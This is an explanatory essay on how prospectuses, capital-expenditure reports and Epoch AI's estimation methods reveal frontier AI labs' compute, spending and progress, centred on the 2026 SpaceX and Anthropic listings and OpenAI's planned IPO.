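# How capital markets and investors' rights reveal the progress of AI labs

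## What AI labs hide, and why raising money exposes it

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. This work costs tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it for compute, the computing capacity a lab uses to research, train and run its models. A large part of the money has come from investors, lenders and business partners, who learn something about how the lab spends it. Some of what they learn ends up in public documents, which competitors and foreign governments can read.

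The price of a contract between two AI developers became public when one of them prepared to sell shares. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, the rocket company that had taken over Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February. Their May 6 announcement left out the price, according to Aesop Academy (2026). On May 20, ahead of its first share sale to the public, SpaceX published a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. In it, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, posted the passage the same day. *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, published by The Deep Dive, reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed the figure to Business Insider. Anthropic did not publish its own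 prospectus until five months later.

As a private company, Anthropic did not have to publish this figure, but SpaceX had to disclose it to its future shareholders. SpaceX's AI business had lost $2.469 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive, and Anthropic's payments at the full rate come to $3.75 billion a quarter, so anyone who valued SpaceX without knowing of the contract would have badly misjudged the AI business. Lawyers call such information material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to invest. A company does not have to disclose information just because it is material, but many legal duties to disclose depend on materiality. Whether information is material also depends on whose shares are for sale. A lab's secret can be material to a supplier's investors, and the supplier may then have to publish it whether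 or not the lab agrees.

### Four things a lab may hide

The monthly payment shows roughly how much compute Anthropic was renting, but not what it was using it for. A lab may try to hide its scale (how much compute it has), its direction (what it is trying to build), its capability (what its models can do, including unreleased ones) and its method (the model design, the training data and the many tricks that make training work). Financial documents reveal some of these much more than others.

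SpaceX's own lab is an example. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus of June 3, put the capacity of the company's two large data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, at about 1.0 gigawatt. It also added the rough number of Nvidia chips SpaceX was renting to Anthropic, which the May version of the passage had left out. SpaceX was nearly as open about its direction. It was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus II, it was developing software agents with Tesla to take over whole workflows on a computer, and it hoped to put data centers in orbit. As evidence of capability, it cited Grok's results on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions, but it could offer only expectations for the models still in training. On method, the summary at the front of the prospectus contains little more than a forecast that future models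 will grow toward "multiple trillions of parameters" (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

Investors need only some of this information. A share is a fraction of a company's ownership, and its price depends on the profits people expect the company to make. Scale directly affects those profits because compute is one of a lab's largest costs. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone comes to $15 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of the company's finances for a broker in private shares, compares that with $47 billion of run-rate revenue, which usually means recent revenue projected over a full year. On those figures, the contract equals about a third of that revenue. Shareholders should also know a lab's general direction, such as whether the money is going into coding assistants or satellites, but they have little use for its research agenda.

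Capability is harder for the market to judge, because customers can try and compare only the models that labs have released. News that an unreleased model was far ahead of everyone else's, or that a year of training had failed, would probably move the share price a great deal, and a lab has strong reasons to keep either secret.

Method matters least to investors. A better way of training a model shows up in the accounts as lower costs, or in the market as a better product, and publishing it would give away part of what the shareholders own. So investors need to know a lab's scale and general direction, would very much like to know its capability, and are probably better off if its method stays secret. These four kinds of information are related, though. A lab's compute limits the models it can train, so a reader who knows its scale can roughly guess its capability.

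### Who pays for frontier AI

Some labs never have to look for investors because a parent company funds them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all publicly traded, are pursuing the most powerful models themselves, and each wants tens of billions of dollars for data centers and researchers, according to askhoma's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. SpaceX has likewise been funding the former xAI. It spent $10.1 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) in the first three months of 2026, including $7.72 billion on AI, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Even a rich parent may seek money from outside investors. By early June, Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

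Suppliers of cloud computing and chips also invest in labs, and much of their money comes back to them. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Under the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Smalera, who collected these figures, also lists Google and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among Anthropic's investors. These companies are publicly listed, and their shareholders expect to hear about large investments and customers.

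Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state, typically buy in through valuation rounds. In a valuation round, a company sells shares to private investors at a negotiated price, which implies a value for the whole company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a value of $965 billion, counting the new money. The buyers, led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, got about 6.7% of the company (65/965). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had raised $122 billion privately in March, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) gives its value as $852 billion.

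Private investors of this size usually negotiate information rights, which entitle them by contract to see accounts, budgets or plans that the public cannot. Statutes also give shareholders some such rights. What investors learn sometimes becomes public. For example, The Wall Street Journal revealed Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026, $4.8 billion, when it reported figures that the company had shared with investors.

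Lenders finance the hardware, so they care less about what a model can do than about which chips secure the loan, where the chips will be and how much they would resell for. At the start of June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, with the chip designer Broadcom supporting part of the chips' resale value. Press reports of the deal gave the type of chip and named four states for the data centers.

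Since 2026, ordinary savers have been paying too. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its first public sale for individual investors. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) expected the shares to reach index funds, which buy all the companies in a market index, and through them Americans' 401(k) retirement plans. Many more people may therefore come to own Anthropic shares without choosing to.

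### The three listings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. The main part of the form is the prospectus. The company may first submit a confidential draft for the SEC to review. The SEC does not vouch for the final document, and SpaceX warned on the cover of its prospectus that claiming otherwise is a crime.

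SpaceX submitted its first draft registration statement on March 30, 2026. That draft, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries a request for confidential treatment, but anyone can now read it because a company that goes ahead with its offering must also release its drafts. SpaceX filed the public version on May 20 and went public in June. The offering raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total after the banks running it used their option on extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). By mid-July the shares were 40% below their peak, according to ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026).

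Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft on June 1, twelve days after SpaceX published the contract. Its registration statement became public on October 26, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. On November 18 the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors wanted more shares than they had received, and the stock closed its first day just above $97, up 17%, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

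Anthropic's IPO came to $81.3 billion, including nearly $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls this a record, which is correct if SpaceX's extra shares are excluded. Anthropic's banks also had a 30-day option to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would raise the total to about $93.5 billion if fully used.

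OpenAI is still private. Soon after Anthropic's June announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. On August 19, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Most recently, its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference on November 4 that he expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

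These differences in status affect how much outsiders can learn, and how often. SpaceX and Anthropic must now file annual reports (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (10-Q) with the SEC, plus shorter reports (8-K) when certain important events occur. OpenAI doesn't have to file these reports. Its figures come out when it chooses to release them, when a business partner has to disclose them, or when somebody leaks them.

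### Rival states and small investors

In a notice to investors, SpaceX urged people to read the prospectus before buying and said they could get it free from EDGAR, the SEC's public database. A foreign intelligence service can get it there too, because there is no legal mechanism for disclosing a document only to investors when the investors are the general public.

A government that regards AI as a source of military and economic power may dislike this exposure. A rival that knows the scale of the leading lab knows roughly what it must spend to keep up. If it also knows the lab's direction, it could avoid dead ends by watching where a well-informed competitor puts its money instead of trying everything itself. Evidence of a large lead in capability might prompt the rival to start a crash program, or to try to steal or sabotage the work. The lab's methods would be the most valuable thing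 to steal, because they would let the rival skip years of research. But secrecy is also risky for the government, because a rival that cannot see what the other side is doing may assume the worst and race harder.

The argument for disclosure starts from the fact that a company selling shares knows far more about itself than the buyers do. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic would bring in nearly $45 billion over its full term, and a company free to choose what it disclosed might have reported only that figure. SpaceX also told investors that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, so the income they could count on at any time was closer to $3.75 billion.

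Small investors depend on such disclosure more than large ones. A venture fund can demand to see a lab's plans and hire engineers to check them. Someone whose retirement plan follows an index has no bargaining power and may not know she owns the shares. If a state excused its leading lab from telling these people about its costs and contracts, they would be buying on trust. Investors who cannot check a seller's claims tend to pay less or not buy, so the lab would have less money for the work the state wanted to protect.

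## Estimating computing power from capital expenditure

Most of the computers that frontier labs use belong to a few listed companies, which report their capital expenditure to shareholders every quarter. Anyone who knows roughly what AI chips cost can use this spending to estimate computing power. The estimates are fairly good for a whole company but weaker for a single lab, because a company's capital expenditure may pay for computers for its own lab and for labs that are its customers, as well as for advertising systems and warehouses.

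### Record spending and a delay at Microsoft

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to company results added up by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their full-year capex forecasts, which investors call guidance, total $720–740 billion.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | 2026 forecast, as of July | 2026 forecast, as of October |
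|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

These figures match reports of the companies' own announcements. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) has the same numbers for Meta, and Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) has the same numbers for Microsoft, the third-quarter capex of Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon's forecast.

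The total mixes different measures, though. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. Meta's capex includes repayments on these leases during the quarter, while Microsoft's includes the new leases it took on. Microsoft's cash spending was $39.37 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Amazon's forecast covers cash spending, but Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases. Two correct published figures for the same company can therefore differ by more than 10%.

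Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its forecast. Its press release for the quarter, *FY27 Q1*, refers investors to a conference call for forecasts, and on that call the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, cut the figure for 2026 by $5 billion. Microsoft had just spent $45.2 billion in a quarter for which it had forecast more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Some contracts for the use of GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip) had slipped to the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), and Microsoft expected its spending to speed up then. The quarter's shortfall and the cut for the year are about the same size, which suggests that Microsoft postponed the spending rather than cancelled it.

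Hood had good reason to explain the cut, because investors who saw only a lower number might have concluded that customers wanted less AI. She told them that demand still exceeded supply, but in doing so she also revealed to competitors what was holding Microsoft back. A year earlier she had said that the company was short of "the space or the power" for its chips, not the chips themselves, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, which added that Microsoft was leasing more to meet demand. Anyone who followed both calls would know that Microsoft had turned to outside suppliers and that some were now late. In November, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cited reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies.

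### How Epoch AI traces chips to their buyers

Capex figures do not show how much a company spent on AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, therefore starts with the companies that sell the chips. Nvidia, by far the largest, reports its revenue from data-center products every quarter. Epoch AI divides chip revenue by average prices, which it gets from analysts, industry researchers and the press:

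chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price per chip

The next step is to find out who bought the chips. Nvidia's regulatory filings give its largest customers' shares of revenue but don't name them, and many of them are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for someone else. Nvidia's comments to investors are more useful. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, it attributed about half of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the same quarter a year later, its chief financial officer said that the top five cloud companies and "hyperscalers" (the biggest operators of data centers) accounted for a little over half. Epoch AI concluded that Meta was the fifth.

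These comments limit the total but leave open how the companies divide it. For that, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's total revenue at 9.3%, and chip counts by the research firm Omdia imply 8.4%. An earlier Bloomberg estimate was 10%, and Epoch AI settled on 9.5% for 2024. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta bought nothing else from Nvidia, so Meta's share of the data-center revenue was higher:

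share of data-center revenue = share of total revenue ÷ 0.88 = 9.5% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11%

Epoch AI then uses capex to test whether the shares are plausible:

Nvidia's share of a company's capex = (company's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue × that revenue) ÷ company's capex

For Meta and Microsoft, this ratio rose to about 30% in 2024. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, the ratio would have fallen, even though Meta's capex was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%, based on what looked reasonable, but the evidence for this is thin. When Epoch AI estimated Meta's Nvidia purchases directly from Meta's capex, it again got a share of about 11%.

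Large buyers also pay less per chip. Suppose that hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d* on the full price. They pay (1 − *d*) times the full price, and the average buyer pays (1 − *hd*) times the full price. So for each dollar, hyperscalers get more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at one half and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about Meta's share, since the choice between 11% and 13% changes the result by almost a fifth.

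Chips differ greatly in power, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that many labs bought in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

The speeds are the chips' maximum rates for calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. As Epoch AI points out, how useful a chip is depends on the task, so two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be able to do the same amount of work.

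None of these inputs is certain, so Epoch AI gives each a range of likely values and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The middle result is the median estimate. The central 90% of the results form the 90% interval, which reflects only the uncertainties that the researchers thought to include.

CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, provides a check on some of this work because it publishes both its revenue and the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI estimated the number of CoreWeave's chips from their power use, assumed rental prices of $2–3 an hour, and calculated that the company should have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion it reported. Different price assumptions could have made the match worse, but the two figures would be unlikely to be this close if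 the chip count were badly wrong.

### Meta's chips in 2025

Meta's capex in 2025 was $72 billion. Epoch AI equates $10 billion with about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue that year, so the total was around $200 billion. Meta's 13% of that comes to

0.13 × $200 billion = $26 billion

which is 36% of its capex. At 11%, Meta would have paid Nvidia $22 billion, or about 31% of its capex. Either way, roughly two thirds of the money went to something else, such as buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips.

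One way to estimate how many chips Meta could have bought with the $26 billion is to divide by the price per GPU. Epoch AI estimates that a server rack with Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell-generation chip, costs just under $50,000 per GPU, including network equipment. At that price, Meta could have bought about 520,000 GPUs. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell GPU as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which brings the total to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The true number is probably a little lower, because Meta was presumably still buying some chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at the start of the year.

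The other way to estimate Meta's purchases is to compare them with Oracle's. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, which came to just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters. Each percentage point was therefore about 67,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's 13% share was about 870,000. If Meta bought at the same rate in the fourth quarter, it bought nearly 1.2 million in the year.

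Meta's own statements allow a further check. In January 2024 it said it planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 Hopper chips by the end of that year. Adding 1.2 or 1.3 million to that gives 1.8 or 1.9 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher figure, 2.3 million. Epoch AI also counts chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, which probably explains part of the difference. Meta also never confirmed whether it had kept to its plan. A rival would learn from this that Meta had about two million H100-equivalents, rather than one million or four million.

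### Why Google and Amazon are harder to read

Meta and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia, so their capex is a reasonable guide to their purchases from it. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. In 2025 Google spent about $90 billion on capex, $18 billion more than Meta, but Epoch AI estimates that it bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, accounting for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Google's own chips, called TPUs, can explain the difference. Google spent an estimated $12–13 billion on the chips alone, based on disclosures by Broadcom, which supplies them. The data centers and other equipment for them probably cost several times as much. Google's capex is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of its Nvidia purchases, but it would also be consistent with quite different estimates.

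Google's total depends more on its TPUs than on its Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's compute at around 5 million H100-equivalents. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Meta bought from Nvidia in 2025.

Amazon has the highest capex of all, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other parts of its retail business. Amazon reports cloud spending separately, and in the third quarter of 2026 its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion total, or 65%. The AWS figure does not show how much went to Nvidia and how much to Amazon's own chip, Trainium. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 was about 9%, like Google's, and considers shares as low as 5% or as high as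 15% unlikely. On revenue of $200 billion, those two shares would be $10 billion and $30 billion.

### From owners to users

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, so estimates of chip ownership reveal little about their computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated the compute that five labs used for research, training and inference (running finished models for users) in December 2025. The five are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI lab) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

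| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure starts from its own disclosures. It has published the power capacity of the data centers it rents: approximately 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into compute, one needs to know how much power each chip takes and how much computing it does:

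H100-equivalents = (power ÷ power per chip) × H100-equivalents per chip

According to its prospectus, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity during 2024, which works out to 1,472 watts per GPU. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to the other parts of the servers and the network. At 1,472 watts each, OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 could have run about 408,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is 386,000 H100-equivalents.

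By the end of 2025 the mix of chips mattered much more. If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would have run about 1.3 million of them. A Blackwell chip takes about 2,080 watts but does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so an all-Blackwell fleet would have come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.7 million, with a 90% interval that covers almost the whole range between these two figures. As long as outsiders don't know which chips OpenAI has, they can estimate its compute only roughly from its power figures. Those figures also understate its growth. Power capacity grew about 9.5-fold in two years, while compute grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents.

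The estimate is consistent with press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute grew steadily from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year, it paid an average of about $1.70 an hour for each. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave charges $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a Blackwell, which is $1.20 per H100-equivalent. A company that rented both would pay an average between $1.20 and $2.

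The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the labs is uncertain. DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, and the top of Meta's is well above the bottom of OpenAI's. SpaceXAI's interval lies below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic but overlaps with Meta's.

Epoch AI nevertheless writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI. "Probably behind" is safer, because the upper end of Anthropic's interval, 1.72 million, almost reaches OpenAI's median. The ratio between the two labs can be better known than either total, and there is some evidence about it. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, and Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic is behind on both measures, but by different amounts, and the memo came from a competitor with an interest in making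 Anthropic look small.

The intervals are widest for the labs inside big listed companies, although their parents publish capex every quarter. The upper limit is 2.7 times the lower one for Meta and 2.5 times for DeepMind, compared with 2.0 for Anthropic and 1.7 for OpenAI. The ratio is only 1.3 for SpaceXAI, because nearly all of its compute was in two large data centers whose capacity outsiders could estimate. A parent company can move chips from one use to another without changing its capex. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's Gemini models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend content. Meta also uses its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. In mid-2025 outside estimates split the chips about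 equally between that work and frontier AI, but Meta has since given frontier AI a higher priority.

### Leases, delays and rented capacity

Leasing can keep a data center out of the tenant's capex altogether. Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data center projects, and will pay rent on the one in Texas from 2028 and the one in Louisiana from 2029. Others are funding the remaining $33 billion or so. Fitzgerald could not tell whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its capex.

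Estimates based on total capex can also understate how many chips a company bought, as with Oracle. Its capex in the four quarters to November 2025 was about $35 billion, half of Meta's for the year, which would suggest that it bought about half as many chips. But Oracle leases its buildings and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex went on equipment, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales from 6% to 7–8%.

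Capex doesn't include leases that have not yet begun or contracts for later purchases, both of which are signs of future growth. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of future leases and other obligations. The purchase commitments were more than four times its expected capex for the year, though they covered inventory and energy as well as data centers.

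The delay between selling a chip and putting it to use makes a company's compute look larger than it is. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips, often to a server manufacturer, and the servers then have to reach the data center and be installed. In early 2025, CoreWeave said it took about three months to start earning money from GPUs after buying them. By the end of the year, it was installing some chips within weeks. The length of the delay matters because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

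Prices also affect the figures. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its capex of $41 billion for the previous quarter reflected higher component prices. Roughly two thirds went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs. By the third quarter, spending on these assets had risen from around $27 billion to $34 billion, or about 75% of capex. Some of this 24% increase came from more expensive memory and storage rather than from buying more chips.

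The companies' totals also don't show who the computers are for. Microsoft said in July that it had added another gigawatt of capacity in a single quarter, more than half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. It did not say how much of this was for OpenAI, other customers or its own models, though it said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier model companies. That leaves a little over $21 billion from the labs, but the cloud total includes office software, so the labs' share of the chips may be much larger than their share of the revenue.

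Epoch AI's totals for the labs' compute exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for cloud customers. Including these chips would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and Anthropic's by roughly as much. Whether to include them depends on what the estimate is for, because OpenAI earns money from this use of its models but cannot use the chips to train a new one.

Rental contracts can also move compute from one lab to another after the chips have been paid for. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic rents all of the Colossus 1 data center, which Epoch AI estimates at around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is about half of the compute SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. Because SpaceX's capex paid for those chips, anyone comparing the two labs by capex alone would have credited them to SpaceXAI instead of Anthropic.

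## What a lab must disclose when it sells shares to the public

Until October 2026, outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's compute from power figures, press reports and a competitor's memo. The registration statement Anthropic published on October 26 replaced some of these estimates with disclosures for which the company is legally liable. The document is more than 300 pages long, and within two days readers had published totals for the company's compute commitments that differed by more than $200 billion.

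### From confidential draft to public company

The SEC's staff send written comments on a company's confidential draft, and the company revises the draft, often several times. Anthropic announced its first draft in a notice under Rule 135, which limits such notices to a few basic facts. Anthropic added that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares.

A company must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, where executives pitch the shares to large investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic's roadshow could therefore start on November 10 at the earliest. A company that abandons its offering before publishing them can keep its drafts private, and OpenAI can still do so because it has not yet filed publicly. The SEC also publishes its staff's comments and the company's answers, normally at least 20 business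 days after the registration takes effect. Anthropic's correspondence with the SEC should start to appear in mid-December.

The first public version is unfinished. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the price and number of shares blank and states on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". It also contains a standard clause that delays when it takes effect. Without this clause, a registration statement takes effect automatically after 20 days, even if the SEC has not finished its review.

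Amendments fill in the blanks and update the figures. Anthropic added its third-quarter results on November 2 and revised its contractual obligations on November 10. Some readers had accused it of leaving the third quarter out of the October version to hide slower growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before that filing. Mowshowitz expected the results in the next amendment. Anthropic could not have withheld them for long anyway, because SEC rules require the accounts in a registration statement to be no more than about four and a half months old when it takes effect. The June accounts would have been too old after mid-November.

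*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, the day of the pricing. Anthropic (2026) announced that when the sale closed on November 20, the banks had bought all the extra shares their option allowed. That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX had raised.

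Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027, and the company must report certain events, such as a major acquisition, within four business days.

### Required items and half-truths

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what registration statements and periodic reports must contain. Item 101 requires a description of the business, including the status of new products under development if material. Item 105 requires the company to describe the risks that could make its shares a bad investment. Item 303 requires managers to analyze the company's results, explain known trends and state how much cash its existing contracts will require. Item 601 requires the company to attach important contracts. It exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends on them heavily, as a lab depends on its main suppliers of compute. Companies can often black out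 parts of the contracts they attach.

US law imposes no general duty to reveal every material fact. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a company's silence is misleading only if the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), shareholders complained that Macquarie Infrastructure, which stored large amounts of high-sulfur fuel oil, had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. The Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even if Item 303 required the information. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the company left out.

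Prospectuses are subject to a stricter law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its legal duty to disclose is therefore strongest when it is raising money from the public.

Suppose a lab has secretly trained a model far better than anything on the market. No rule requires it to announce this simply because investors would like to know. If it is selling shares, though, it must consider whether the model is a product under development whose status is material, or part of a trend its managers must discuss. It also cannot write that it has nothing better than its released models. A lawyer would naturally advise it to describe its progress in general terms, which satisfies the rules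 as long as the description is not misleading.

### The size of the compute bill

The most useful figures for a competitor are probably those for compute and infrastructure, Anthropic's largest operating expense.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 71% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
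| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives the compute expense for the first half of the year, $8.945 billion. Subtracting second-quarter figures from first-half figures gives those for the first quarter.

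虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a detailed Chinese breakdown of the filing, appeared at 9:53 a.m. China time on October 27, less than ten hours after Forlini's article. It covers revenue, customers, suppliers, cash and safety risks. It contains at least one error. It gives compute as 48% of revenue for the first half of 2026, but that is the figure for the second quarter alone. The half-year share was 55% (8.945/16.286).

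In the same breakdown, compute was 160% of revenue in 2025, or about $7.3 billion. The leaks in the press reports discussed earlier were therefore roughly right. In those reports, Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was a little over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion. The figure in the accounts comes to 46%, but it may cover more than cloud bills.

An outsider can also turn the bill into an estimate of computing power:

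average H100-equivalents = cost for the quarter ÷ (hours in the quarter × price per H100-equivalent per hour)

At $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for renting an H100 from CoreWeave, $9.86 billion would rent 2.2 million H100-equivalents for all 2,208 hours of the third quarter. At $1.20, its assumption for the newer Blackwell chips, it would rent 3.7 million. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million for December 2025, so Anthropic's compute had probably doubled or tripled in less than a year. The range is wide because the prices Anthropic actually pays are uncertain and some of the money went to infrastructure other than chips.

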